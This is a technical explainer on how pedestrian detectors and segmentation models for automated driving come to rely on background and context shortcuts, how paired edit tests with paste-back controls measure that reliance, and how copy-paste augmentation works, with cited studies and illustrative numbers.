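# Reducing background and context shortcuts when training driving perception models

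## How a driving model comes to rely on background and context

An automated vehicle's perception system uses cameras and other sensors to work out where the road runs, which shapes are pedestrians, cars or cyclists, and how far away they are. For camera images, it consists largely of deep neural networks trained on many thousands of labelled street scenes. A network can score well on test images and still recognise a pedestrian partly from the pavement, the crossing or the parked cars nearby, so it may miss a pedestrian where these are absent. Researchers have tried to remove this dependence during training, some by changing the images and others by changing the training objective.

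### What the networks take in and put out

A detector takes an image and outputs a list of boxes. Each box has four coordinates, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the rest of the system discards boxes that score below a threshold. A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, pavement, person or sky, to every pixel. It computes a score for each class at each pixel and picks the class with the highest score. Much of the research on shortcuts uses image classification, a simpler task in which the model gives the whole image one label and doesn't locate anything.

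Whether a predicted box counts as correct depends on how much it overlaps the box an annotator drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of equal size are offset sideways by a third of their width, they share two thirds of a box and cover four thirds, so their IoU is 0.5, a common minimum for a match. A predicted box with no matching object is a false positive, and an object with no matching box is a false negative, or miss. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more of the objects (higher recall) but usually admits more wrong boxes (lower precision). Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve across all thresholds. For segmentation, researchers compute IoU over pixels for each class and report the mean.

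Such averages can hide the errors that matter most on a road. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested on COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs, and found that changed surroundings mainly cause false negatives, which AP can mask. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) draw on their work at Bosch to point out that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck, yet the standard training loss does not distinguish between the two errors.

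### A person on a motorway lane

Suppose a team trains a pedestrian detector on city recordings in which nearly every person stands or walks on a pavement or crossing. The detector does very well on test images from the same recordings, but it later fails to detect a person lying on a motorway lane after an accident.

The person's head, trunk and limbs are core features, meaning features of the object itself that make the label "pedestrian" true. The background is every pixel outside the person's outline, here asphalt, lane markings and a crash barrier. Context is the information that the surroundings provide about an object: the type of scene, the other objects that occur with it, and its usual place and size in the scene. Background and context overlap, but a pedestrian cut out and set on plain white has lost the background and still keeps some context through its position and size in the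 frame.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. Pavement is an example for this detector. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper from outside computer vision, formalises this by splitting the input z into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label y that the core part lacks, but during deployment it carries none. Real streets fall somewhere between these two conditions. Pavement is a good sign of pedestrians in town but useless on the motorway, so whether it is a shortcut depends on where the car is driving.

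Test images from the same source as the training images don't reveal a shortcut, because they share the correlation it relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network handled new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. The paper's best-known example is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails when the cow stands on a beach.

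Pedestrian detectors show a similar pattern. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) found that the leading detectors of the time did well on the dataset they were trained on and poorly on others. But datasets differ in many ways besides context, and the motorway example also involves an unusual posture, because the person is lying down. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that the miss rate of detectors pre-trained on CityPersons, a set of urban pedestrian images, varies with body pose and rises significantly when any single joint is hidden. A miss on the motorway could therefore come from the unfamiliar posture, the unfamiliar place or both.

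### How training produces the reliance

During training, the network repeatedly makes a prediction for a labelled image, a loss function measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it. The common cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. This loss doesn't depend on which pixels the network used to arrive at p. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) notes in its review of the subject that the network may therefore learn to use any feature that lowers the error.

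Street images contain many background features that help predict where objects are. The model in *Hidden Footprints* (2020) learned to use street images to predict where people could walk, including places where the images showed nobody. This is possible only because street layout and the presence of people are correlated. A detector can also use the layout, because its internal features for each location combine information from a wide area around it. This mixes information about an object with information about its surroundings before the network predicts a class.

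Surroundings are also often easier to learn. A pavement is a large, fairly uniform surface, whereas people vary in clothing, posture and which parts of them a parked car hides. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) compared datasets in which the spurious feature was easier to learn than the core feature with datasets in which it was harder. A ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, learned the spurious feature only when it was easier. For a simplified two-layer network, *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves that early in training the output depends almost entirely on the spurious feature if that feature is much less noisy than the core feature, even when the core feature predicts the class better.

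Context reduces the training loss most on small and blurred objects, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose "person" and "no person" are equally likely at the outset, and the evidence from the body and from the context is independent once the label is fixed, so that their odds multiply. A distant pedestrian covers a few blurred pixels, which favour "person" by 2 to 1. These pixels alone give a probability of 67 per cent and a loss of 0.41. If the pavement favours "person" by 10 to 1, the combined odds are 20 to 1, the probability rises to 95 per cent and the loss falls to 0.05. For a pedestrian close to the car, whose body alone gives odds of 1,000 to 1, the pavement reduces the loss from 0.001 to 0.0001. The reduction in loss is therefore about 400 times as large for the distant pedestrian as for the near one, so almost all the pressure to learn context comes from the hard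 cases.

If the person is on a motorway, the body might favour "person" by 20 to 1 while the lane counts against it by 100 to 1. The combined odds are then 1 to 5, or a probability of 17 per cent, so a detector that discards everything under 25 per cent would miss the person. The body alone would have given 95 per cent. A real network does not separate its evidence into two factors like this. But if its training set contains no person on a motorway lane, nothing in the data limits how heavily the lane may count against one.

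In experiments, models rely more on context to recognise small objects than large ones. *Empirical Upper Bound in Object Detection and More* (2019) removed the background from COCO images and kept the objects, and detection accuracy rose for large objects but fell for small ones. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) found the same pattern in object retrieval, the task of finding pictures that match a given object. Without context, the ten networks it compared kept only 4 to 33 per cent of their performance on the smallest third of objects, against 47 to 98 per cent on the largest third. People also rely on context when an image is poor. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020) reproduces a well-known demonstration in which a blurred shape looks like a car in one street scene and like a pedestrian when it is turned by ninety degrees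 and placed in another.

The network still represents the core features as it comes to rely on shortcuts. *Complexity Matters* (2024) studied this with artificial data whose features are logical functions of differing complexity. Easier spurious features slowed the learning of core features, and the network kept representing the spurious features even after it had learned the core ones well. The paper also cites earlier work in which ordinary training taught a network the harder core features, provided the spurious correlation was imperfect. Most remedies make use of this condition, since a modest number of counterexamples can be enough to meet it.

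### Why driving data make it worse

Unlike photographs on the web, which come from many cameras at many angles, driving images come from a camera in a fixed position on a car, pointing along a road. A network can therefore learn a good deal about a pixel's class from its height in the image alone. Choi, Kim and Choo (2020), in *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky*, measured this effect on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes with a label for every pixel. Road makes up 36.9 per cent of all pixels, but 87.9 per cent in the lower third of the image and 0.006 per cent in the upper third. Knowing which third a pixel is in reduces the entropy, a measure of the uncertainty about its class, from 1.84 to an average of 1.26.

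The cars also drive the same streets repeatedly. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured the resulting overlap in two widely used driving datasets. In nuScenes, which covers about five square kilometres of Boston and Singapore, roughly 80 per cent of the validation samples and 85 per cent of the test samples lie within five metres of a training sample. For Argoverse 2, the figures are 45 and 42 per cent. The paper studies online mapping, which predicts lane dividers, road edges and crossings from sensor data. When training and test areas no longer overlapped, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean AP. The paper suggests that a network may recall a memorised map from buildings and traffic signs. This result does not carry over directly to pedestrian detection, because pedestrians move between visits, but the scenery that serves as context stays in place. Cityscapes avoids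 the overlap by assigning each city to a single split, as Abrecht and colleagues note.

Simulated data can add its own correlations. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, reports that pedestrians in the CARLA driving simulator are present only when they matter to the scenario, so a model may learn to react strongly to their mere presence. Real-world counterexamples are scarce because volunteers can't safely lie in front of a moving vehicle. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017), a dataset for detecting people from vehicles in orchards, used a mannequin for every recording of a person falling or lying in the vehicle's path.

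### What a segmentation model used on Cityscapes

Correlations in the data do not prove that a given network uses them. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, devised a way to find out which surroundings count. Their method keeps the object, paints everything else in one colour, and searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that must return before the network's score for the object recovers. Formally, it looks for the mask M, with values between 0 and 1, that minimises

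λ · (size of M) + average over the object of max(f(x) − f(x_M), 0),

where f is the network's score for the class in question, x the original image, x_M the image with only the object and the part of the surroundings that M restores, and λ a weight that keeps the mask small. An empty mask means that the object alone was enough. As a check, the team first planted a bias in artificial images by tying a digit to a background texture, and the method located the texture reliably.

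They then applied it to 500 Cityscapes images and a segmentation network called DeepLabv3+. For bicycles of at least 10,000 pixels, the important surroundings lay mostly on the pavement rather than the road. In a second count, which included correctly labelled segments down to 625 pixels, pavement had 19 per cent and road 18, so the preference looks slight outside the large, near cases. The results for riders are clearer. When the network labelled a rider correctly, 22 per cent of the important context lay on bicycles and 11 per cent on buildings. When it mistook a rider for a pedestrian, the shares were 10 and 24 per cent. These percentages show where the useful context lies but not how much the network needs it. They also come from one compact network from 2019, and newer models may rely on different parts of the context.

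### Help and harm

Context reliance, the amount by which a model's output changes when only the context changes, is not a fault in itself. Designers of pedestrian detectors once added context deliberately, for instance by requiring that pedestrians stand on the ground plane. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (2014) reports that such methods lowered the miss rate on the Caltech pedestrian benchmark by 3 to 7 percentage points. Choi and colleagues measured how much a pixel's height in the image reveals about what the pixel shows, then built a module that uses this information and improved segmentation on two datasets. During training, they randomly shifted the height signal by up to two positions so that the network would not rely too heavily on the object heights seen from one camera mounting.

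Removing context can also lower accuracy. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), 35 image classifiers lost about 12 to 16 percentage points of accuracy when objects were placed on plain or noisy backgrounds. The useful context may be close to the object. In *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (2022), two detectors did best on COCO images when about 100 pixels of surroundings were visible on each side of the object, and did worse as more of the scene was restored.

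Reliance on context becomes harmful when it leads a model to ignore core features that are clear enough to identify an object, or to detect an object that is not there. Pavement can help a model confirm a faint figure at dusk, but the same learned association is harmful if the model misses a clearly visible person in a motorway lane because there is no pavement. A remedy should therefore reduce the harmful effect while keeping the useful one, and should avoid shifted reliance, in which the model drops one shortcut and relies more on another.

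*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey by German car makers, suppliers and research institutes, treats the dataset as one of the main places to intervene, and five of the six remedies below change it. Copy-paste augmentation cuts labelled objects out of some training images and inserts them into others, so that a pedestrian can appear on a motorway. Background replacement keeps the object and changes everything around it; when the backgrounds are drawn at random, it is called background randomisation. Erasing removes things that usually accompany an object, such as the car beside the pavement in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2019). Synthetic tranches are successive batches of rendered images, each specified using results from the previous one, as in the German research project KI Absicherung. A concept-enforcing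 loss leaves the images unchanged and adds a training term that makes the network represent or predict chosen human concepts, such as heads, arms and legs. Targeted data collection searches for or records real scenes of a kind that the training set lacks, using a mannequin if necessary.

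## How to test whether a remedy reduced the reliance

To claim that retraining with one of these remedies made a pedestrian detector rely less on context, a team needs to show that the detector's output changes less than before when only a pedestrian's surroundings change. The team also needs to show that accuracy on ordinary street images is about the same as before, and that the detector has not instead come to rely more on other cues, such as the pedestrian's position or size in the frame.

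### Why average precision is not enough

AP on a normal test set measures only ordinary accuracy, because the test images share the correlations of the training images. Rare cases also have little effect on an average. In an invented test set of 1,000 pedestrians, 950 are on pavements and crossings and 50 are in the carriageway. Before retraining, the detector finds 874 of the first group and 20 of the second, or 894 in all. Afterwards it finds 865 and 35, or 900 in all. Recall for people in the carriageway has risen from 40 to 70 per cent, but overall recall has risen by only 0.6 points, which a team could easily mistake for noise.

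Models that do well on average can also be the ones that context misleads most. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) ranked 18 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by the usual measure, their errors on questions about random objects. They then ranked the models by how often they reported an absent object that the scene suggested, such as a remote control. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.15, where 1 would mean the same order, so a model's place in the usual ranking said almost nothing about how often context misled it.

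### The paired test and its control

A paired test compares a model's output on an image and on a copy with one cue changed. To test reliance on background, the team cuts each pedestrian out along the outline, places the cut-out in a different scene and counts how many pedestrians the detector finds in each version. The body, clothing and posture stay the same, so an unfamiliar posture can't explain a difference between the counts.

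But editing leaves marks, such as a hard edge or a faint halo around the person, and the detector may react to those. As a control, the team makes a second copy of the image, cuts out the pedestrian, fills the hole and pastes the pedestrian back in the same place with the same software. Without filling the hole, pasting would only reproduce the original image. The reliance on background is the miss rate after background replacement minus the miss rate on this control. Mohammad and Younis likewise define reliance as the error after a misleading edit minus the error after a matched edit that does not mislead.

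An image classification experiment in *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the control matters. The team sorted part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, vehicle and insect. They then tested two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on images from the nine classes. The networks scored 96.2 and 96.3 per cent on the original test images, but 76.3 and 75.6 per cent when objects were pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. Both drops are about 20 points, but they include any effect of the pasting itself. As a control, the team pasted objects onto backgrounds from other images of the same class, and the ImageNet network scored 82.3 per cent and the other 89.9. Compared with this control, backgrounds from random classes lowered accuracy by 6.0 points for the ImageNet network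 and 14.3 for the other.

An object placed in another photograph of the right class may have the wrong lighting or scale for its new scene, whereas an object pasted back into its own image matches in both. Pasting back therefore doesn't reproduce all the unnaturalness of a replaced background. A driving team could use both controls, placing each pedestrian back in its own image, then on a different pavement, and finally on a motorway.

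Edits that erase an object need further checks, because a shadow may remain. When Mohammad and Younis ran an object detector on 100 images from which they had erased an object, it still detected the object in 20. Dropping those images lowered the average reliance across 30 models from 0.274 to 0.228 but barely changed the models' ranking. They also tested two models with placebo edits, which repainted patches of empty background about as large as the object. These shifted the models' answers roughly a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

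A new background can also make the object harder to see, which is a separate problem from reliance on context. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), a seal detector missed the animal in only 42 of 660 composite photographs, which showed 44 seals in 15 environments each. Beaches, rocky ground and winter scenes accounted for 29 of the misses, while offices and cities caused almost none. Because beaches are a usual setting for seals, the more likely explanation is that sand, rock and snow obscured the animals. A team should therefore report results for each type of background separately.

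The count should also include unedited objects. *FOCUS* (2021) cites earlier work in which pasting an object into an image made a detector miss other objects elsewhere in it.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented for illustration. The test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, and the team runs the detector on all three versions of every image, before and after retraining.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
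|---|---|---|
| Found in the original images | 900 | 890 |
| Found in the paste-back control | 860 | 870 |
| Found after background replacement | 700 | 800 |
| Extra misses from editing | 40 | 20 |
| Extra misses from the background | 160 | 70 |

Before retraining, the detector finds 200 fewer pedestrians on replaced backgrounds than in the original images. Pasting alone causes 40 of these misses, which the team measures with a control in which they paste the pedestrians back onto their original backgrounds. The new backgrounds therefore cause the other 160. After retraining, they cause only 70, and the loss as a share of the pedestrians found in the control has fallen from 19 to 8 per cent.

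The drop on the originals, from 900 to 890, may be chance. If the retrained detector lost 40 pedestrians and gained 30 others, chance alone could easily produce a net change of about 8 in either direction. The fall in editing misses from 40 to 20 deserves more attention, particularly if the remedy added pasted pedestrians to the training images. That would have exposed the detector to cut edges during training, and it may even have learned to treat them as a sign of a person. The team can check this by pasting in litter bins or patches of empty pavement and counting false detections.

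The remedy looks good so far, but the team has tested only one cue. Suppose it now moves each pedestrian to an unusual position in the frame with similar surroundings, so that the background changes as little as possible. Before retraining, the detector finds 800 of the moved pedestrians, 60 fewer than in the paste-back control. The retrained detector finds 870 in the control, so it should find at least about 810 after the move if its reliance on position has not grown. If it finds only 720, position now causes 150 misses, 90 more than before retraining, which offsets the 90 misses the remedy removed on backgrounds.

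A size probe works the same way, except that shrinking a pedestrian also removes pixels, so some loss is unavoidable. If the old detector found 690 pedestrians at half their height, 170 fewer than in its control, the retrained one should find at least about 700. The team can conclude that the remedy did not increase reliance on position or size only if both results are at or above these levels, allowing for chance.

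Each cue needs its own test, because a model that relies less on one may still rely on another. Mohammad and Younis measured how much each of 18 models relied on scene context and on misleading text pasted into the image. The correlation between the two was −0.34, with a confidence interval from −0.76 to 0.20, so a model's reliance on one did not reliably predict its reliance on the other.

### Real out-of-context images

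Edited images isolate one cause but are artificial, so researchers also test on real out-of-context images, which show an object without its usual surroundings or the surroundings without the object. The UnRel dataset contains more than 1,000 photographs of objects in unusual relations to each other. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) used it alongside the Cut-and-paste dataset, whose 2,259 edited images combine four object sizes with four kinds of context, including matching and mismatched ones. FOCUS collects images of familiar objects in common and uncommon settings.

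A team can also create such a test by dividing up an ordinary dataset, without editing any images. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* splits COCO into images with at least two objects and images with only one. A classifier trained on the first group is tested on the second, where it must recognise objects without the other objects that usually appear with them. Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked COCO images by how often each object occurs in that type of scene.

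None of these is a driving dataset, and real images differ in more than context, as the motorway example did in posture. The edited and real tests therefore work best together, and there is some evidence that they rank models similarly. Mohammad and Younis measured models' reliance on context with 100 edited images, and the models that relied on it more also tended to report absent objects more often in unedited photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The edited images were much less useful for predicting the error rate itself. On one group of COCO test sets, the predicted error averaged 37 per cent, while the actual error was about 8 per cent. A paired test can therefore show which of two detectors relies more on context, but its miss rate does not predict how often a detector will miss objects on the road.

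### Worst-group accuracy and the gap between groups

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where it does worst. With pavement as the shortcut, the groups would be pedestrians on pavements, pedestrians elsewhere, pavements without pedestrians, and other places without pedestrians. A detector has no fixed list of "no pedestrian" examples, so the team would measure recall in the two groups with pedestrians and false detections per image in the two without.

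In the invented test set with 50 people in the carriageway, recall for that group rises from 40 to 70 per cent, and the gap between it and the pavement group narrows from 52 to 21 points. With so few people, a modest gain could be luck, because the standard error is about 7 points when a detector finds 20 of 50.

A gap between groups can have several causes. People in the carriageway may score worse because they are farther away or more often hidden, for instance. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, used matching to account for such differences. They trained a segmentation network on street images from the CARLA simulator, which builds its pedestrians from a limited set of 3D figures, and compared the IoU for different figures. One figure scored 0.16 lower than a strong one, but the gap shrank to 0.01 when they matched pedestrians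 of the two figures on features such as distance, visibility and size. For a second weak figure, matching widened the gap from 0.18 to 0.22, so the figure itself was probably the problem and more training images of it might help. The analysis left out pedestrians that the network had missed completely, which are the cases that matter most for a detector. The same method would let a team compare people in the carriageway with people on the pavement at equal distance and visibility.

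### Small and off-centre objects

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) built a test set called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet to find out how an object's size and position affect background reliance in image classification. They cropped objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and pasted the objects at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, onto either their own backgrounds or random ones. The own-background images are therefore close to a paste-back control. The table gives the accuracy (%) of ConvNeXt-Base, the strongest of the five networks they tested, which scores 85.9% on the ordinary validation images.

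| Object's share of the image | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.8 | 67.4 | 76.5 | 60.9 |
| 14% | 74.4 | 50.8 | 70.1 | 46.5 |
| 6% | 59.6 | 20.2 | 50.1 | 15.0 |

When the object is in the centre, the wrong background lowers accuracy by 12 points if the object is large and 39 if it is small. Moving the object to the corner lowers accuracy further, but by much less than shrinking it does. A harder version of the test uses ten classes that networks recognise mainly from the object itself, nine of them dog breeds, and puts them on backgrounds that strongly suggest another class, such as a volleyball court. With the smallest objects in the corner, four of the five networks got none right. The crops are rectangular and include a little of the original background, which weakens the test.

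Higher accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably mean less reliance on the background. A ResNet-50 trained with a package of standard augmentations scored 80.3 per cent on ordinary images, against 76.1 for one trained without them. But on large objects in the corner with a random background, the augmented model scored 36.4 per cent, against 46.6 for the other, even though it was more accurate on the same objects with their own background.

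Fatima and colleagues compared ways of retraining a ResNet-50 on images in which small objects on random backgrounds were rare. Their "hard" groups are small and medium objects on random backgrounds, and their "easy" groups are medium and large objects on their own backgrounds. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the hard groups from 16.5 to 57.6 per cent and reached 74.8 per cent on the easy ones. Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on equal numbers from each group, scored 2 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the hard groups and 2 points lower on the easy ones. Just Train Twice, which repeats the images that a first model got wrong, scored 46.5 per cent on the hard groups and 60.9 on the easy ones. Its gap between the groups was 14 points, compared with 17 for ordinary fine-tuning, but it did worse on both, so reporting the gap alone would be misleading.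 Fine-tuning on equal numbers from all groups did better than both methods, scoring about 62 per cent on the hard groups and 75 on the easy ones.

### Accuracy that may not come back

Even after balanced training, models did much worse on the smallest objects, and part of that loss may be permanent. Xiao and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary images needed the background to classify about 35 per cent of images correctly. That figure reflects what those networks had learned to use, and a network trained differently might need the background less. Human performance is a better guide to how much information an object's pixels contain. In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), people who saw only the box around an object identified 14 per cent of the smallest objects and 67 per cent of the largest. Seeing the whole image made them 4.7 times as accurate on the smallest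 objects and 1.1 times as accurate on the largest. A computer model in the same experiment became 2.5 times as accurate on the smallest objects and 1.05 times as accurate on the largest.

A pedestrian's size in the image mostly reflects distance. On the Caltech benchmark, pedestrians at least 80 pixels tall are typically within 20 metres of the car. *Too Far to See?* (2017) cites a detector with an average miss rate of 3.3 per cent for these near pedestrians and 60.5 per cent for all smaller ones. Detectors have improved since, so only the pattern is still informative, not the exact figures. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) examined blur and contrast as possible causes and concluded that the difficulty came from the small number of pixels. It recommended using the surrounding context and earlier video frames. Partly hidden pedestrians pose a similar problem, because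 when only a head shows above a parked car, the detector has little other evidence of a person.

A team should therefore report ordinary accuracy by distance and visibility, and decide before retraining how much loss it will accept in each band. Any loss on near, fully visible pedestrians is hard to justify, since their bodies supply plenty of evidence. Farther away, the team has to weigh losses against gains. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 990 of 1,000 distant pedestrians are in usual places and 10 are not. A model retrained to ignore context might find 564 of the 990 instead of 594, and 5 of the 10 instead of 2, losing 30 detections and gaining 3. That trade may still be worthwhile, because the car will usually get a better view of people on the pavement as it approaches, whereas each second of delay in detecting someone lying in its lane shortens the distance left for braking.

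## Pasting objects into new scenes

Driving datasets contain thousands of labelled pedestrians and many images of empty road, but hardly any images of a person lying in a lane. Copy-paste augmentation combines the pedestrians and roads to create the missing images. It needs no new recordings, and software can generate the images during training, so the detector keeps receiving new combinations.

### The steps

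For each new training image, the software

1. picks an object from one image, along with its mask, which marks the pixels that belong to it;
2. rescales the object and sometimes flips, rotates or recolours it;
3. picks a position in a second image, either at random or by a rule about where such objects belong;
4. copies the object's pixels to that position and blends the edge;
5. corrects the labels of anything the object now hides;
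6. adds the result to a training mix that usually still contains unaltered images.

Blending sets each pixel to α · (pasted pixel) + (1 − α) · (original pixel), where α is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. With only these two values, a coat pasted over asphalt has an abrupt edge. Blurring α gives it values between 0 and 1 along the outline, which makes the transition gradual. If the coat has a brightness of 40 and the asphalt 120, a pixel where α is 0.5 gets 80.

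The labels need correcting because a pasted pedestrian may cover a parked car. The software removes the hidden pixels from the car's mask, shrinks its bounding box to fit the visible part, and deletes the label if almost none of the car is visible. Otherwise the loss would penalise the detector for missing a car that the image no longer shows.

Drawing masks by hand is slow, and many driving datasets have only boxes. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid, 2018) found that masks a network had estimated from boxes worked almost as well as hand-drawn ones. The experiments used PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object categories, and trained a separate detector for each category. Pasting raised AP from 58.0 to 64.0 with hand-drawn masks and to 63.0 with estimated ones.

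### Random positions or suitable ones

Those gains came from pasting objects only where they were likely to occur. To find such places, Dvornik and colleagues cropped the region around each labelled box, blanked out the box and trained a second network to predict the missing object from its surroundings, or "background" if there was none. To augment an image, they drew 200 random boxes and ran the network on the surroundings of each. They kept the boxes that scored above 0.7 and filled at most two of them with objects of a suitable size. When they pasted objects at random positions instead, AP was lower than with ordinary training.

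In *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020) took two random images, rescaled and flipped each, and pasted a random subset of the objects from one onto the other, without using a context model. The resulting images could show giraffes among soccer players, but accuracy still rose in all six model configurations they tested, by 1.3 points of box AP on average. When they trained on only a tenth of COCO, the gain was 4.8 to 6.9 points, depending on how strongly they also rescaled the images.

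| Study, detector and test set | No pasting | Random pasting | Context-guided pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dvornik and colleagues, BlitzNet, VOC | 58.0 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| Dvornik and colleagues, BlitzNet, COCO | 27.3 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Dvornik and colleagues, Mask R-CNN, COCO | 38.6 | 36.9 | 39.1 |
| Ghiasi and colleagues, Mask R-CNN, COCO | 48.5 | 50.0 | not tested |

The figures are box AP. The VOC row uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the COCO rows average over that threshold and stricter ones, so figures are comparable only within a row.

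### Why the two studies disagree

Neither the amount of data nor the task explains the conflict. Both teams trained Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object, on the full COCO set of about 118,000 images and measured box accuracy, yet they got opposite results from random pasting.

Training length looks like a better explanation, because Ghiasi and colleagues trained some models for 576 epochs, or passes through the data. But they also report a gain of 1.0 point after 48 epochs, which is about as long as Dvornik and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN with pasted objects (360,000 steps of 16 images).

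Ghiasi and colleagues also rescaled images by factors from 0.1 to 2.0, a much wider range than the usual 0.8 to 1.25. This raised accuracy a great deal, but copy-paste added more accuracy with the usual range than with the wide one. In a separate test, widening the range for the image that supplied the pasted objects added only 0.3 points. Strong rescaling is therefore unlikely to be the reason random pasting worked.

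A more promising explanation is that the two teams meant different things by "random". Ling, Huang and Hur (2022), in *Humans need not label more humans*, point out that the method of Ghiasi and colleagues pastes objects at the positions they had in their original image. Rescaling and cropping shift these positions, but they shift all the objects from an image together. People from the lower half of one street photograph will therefore often land in the lower half of another, at sizes consistent with one another. This method chooses the new scene at random but partly preserves the layout, whereas Dvornik and colleagues also chose each object's position at random, which destroyed the layout.

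The effect also depends on the category. In the VOC experiment, random pasting lowered AP for dining tables from 61.0 to 45.3 and for boats from 47.8 to 41.9, but AP barely changed for people (66.7 to 67.0) and cars (69.7 to 70.0). Ling and colleagues trained on people only and pasted them at fully random positions, and AP for people on ordinary COCO images rose slightly, from 48.7 to 49.2. People and cars appear in so many kinds of photographs that an odd position may hurt detection less than it does for boats. However, driving datasets are narrower than VOC or COCO, and pedestrians appear in fewer places in them, so this tolerance may not carry over.

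Neither study settles the matter, because Ghiasi and colleagues did not try a context model within their own training recipe.

### Traffic cones on the road

The best-documented use of pasting in driving involves traffic cones, which are rare in ordinary recordings. In *Traffic Context Aware Data Augmentation for Rare Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Li, Song and colleagues pasted cones into street images, trained a YOLOv5 detector on those images and tested it on real cones. Before pasting, another network marked the drivable area, lane lines and other road users in each image. The software then placed cones in the drivable area, preferably along lane lines, and avoided hiding them completely behind vehicles.

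The size and height of a cone in the image follow from its distance. For a camera at height h_cam above a flat road, with focal length f (in pixels) and image centre c, a point on the road at distance d appears in row

y = f · h_cam / d + c,

counting rows from the top, and an object of real height h_real is f · h_real / d pixels tall. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels, the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the centre is row 540. A cone 0.7 metres tall and 20 metres away then stands on row 615 and is 35 pixels tall. At 50 metres it stands on row 570 and is only 14 pixels tall. A team can place a pedestrian with the same two formulas.

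| How the cones were pasted | AP | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 14.7 | 89.0 | 21.8 |
| On the road area | 13.8 | 91.3 | 21.4 |
| On the road area, sized by distance | 17.9 | 90.6 | 27.1 |
| All steps, with colour matching and blending | 21.4 | 84.4 | 33.9 |

Confining pasted cones to the road did not raise AP by itself, but matching their size to their distance added 4.1 points. After random pasting, the detector also mistook taillights, traffic lights and patches of sky for cones. This is plausibly because it was trained on cones in the sky, and so did not learn to discount small orange shapes high in the image. Here, the context that cones stand on the ground was useful for detection.

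Pasting cones also lowered mean AP on cars, trucks, buses, pedestrians and bicycles, from 58.1 in a detector trained without cones to 55.5 with the full method. Random pasting lowered it to 55.7, so careful placement did not cause the loss. Pasted cones worked best as a supplement to real ones. On a smaller training set of 5,000 images, AP was 19.2 with real cones, 18.6 with cones pasted from just 90 cut-outs, and 28.1 with both.

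### People hidden behind other people

Copy-paste can also create examples of one person hiding another. Ling and colleagues trained on COCO images of people and tested on OCHuman, a set of photographs of heavily overlapping people. Neither is a driving dataset. Pasting people at random positions raised AP for their outlines from 16.5 to 18.6 on the validation images and from 16.6 to 17.8 on the test images.

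They then pasted each person near someone already in the image, so that the two would overlap more often. When they also varied the colours, sizes and rotations of the pasted people and set a minimum size, AP reached 19.5 and 18.6. Pasting near existing people also let them paste fewer people, one to three per image, which shortened training. The method raised the AP of Mask2Former, a stronger and more recent network, from 26.7 to 28.9 on the validation images, compared with 28.0 for the method of Ghiasi and colleagues.

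Most attempts at realism made the results worse. Matching the size of pasted people to those already in the image lowered validation AP by 0.6 points, and using a smaller set of more accurate masks lowered it by 0.4. Ling and colleagues conclude that variety mattered more than realism. Cones gained most from realistic size, but their case was different because all the cones in the main experiment were pasted, so the detector had no real ones from which to learn how size varies with distance.

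Pasting people beside existing people strengthens the correlation between a person and other people nearby, which a driving team may want to weaken. A detector trained this way might do better in crowds but no better, or even worse, on someone alone in a lane. The study did not examine this side effect.

### Average precision against broken correlations

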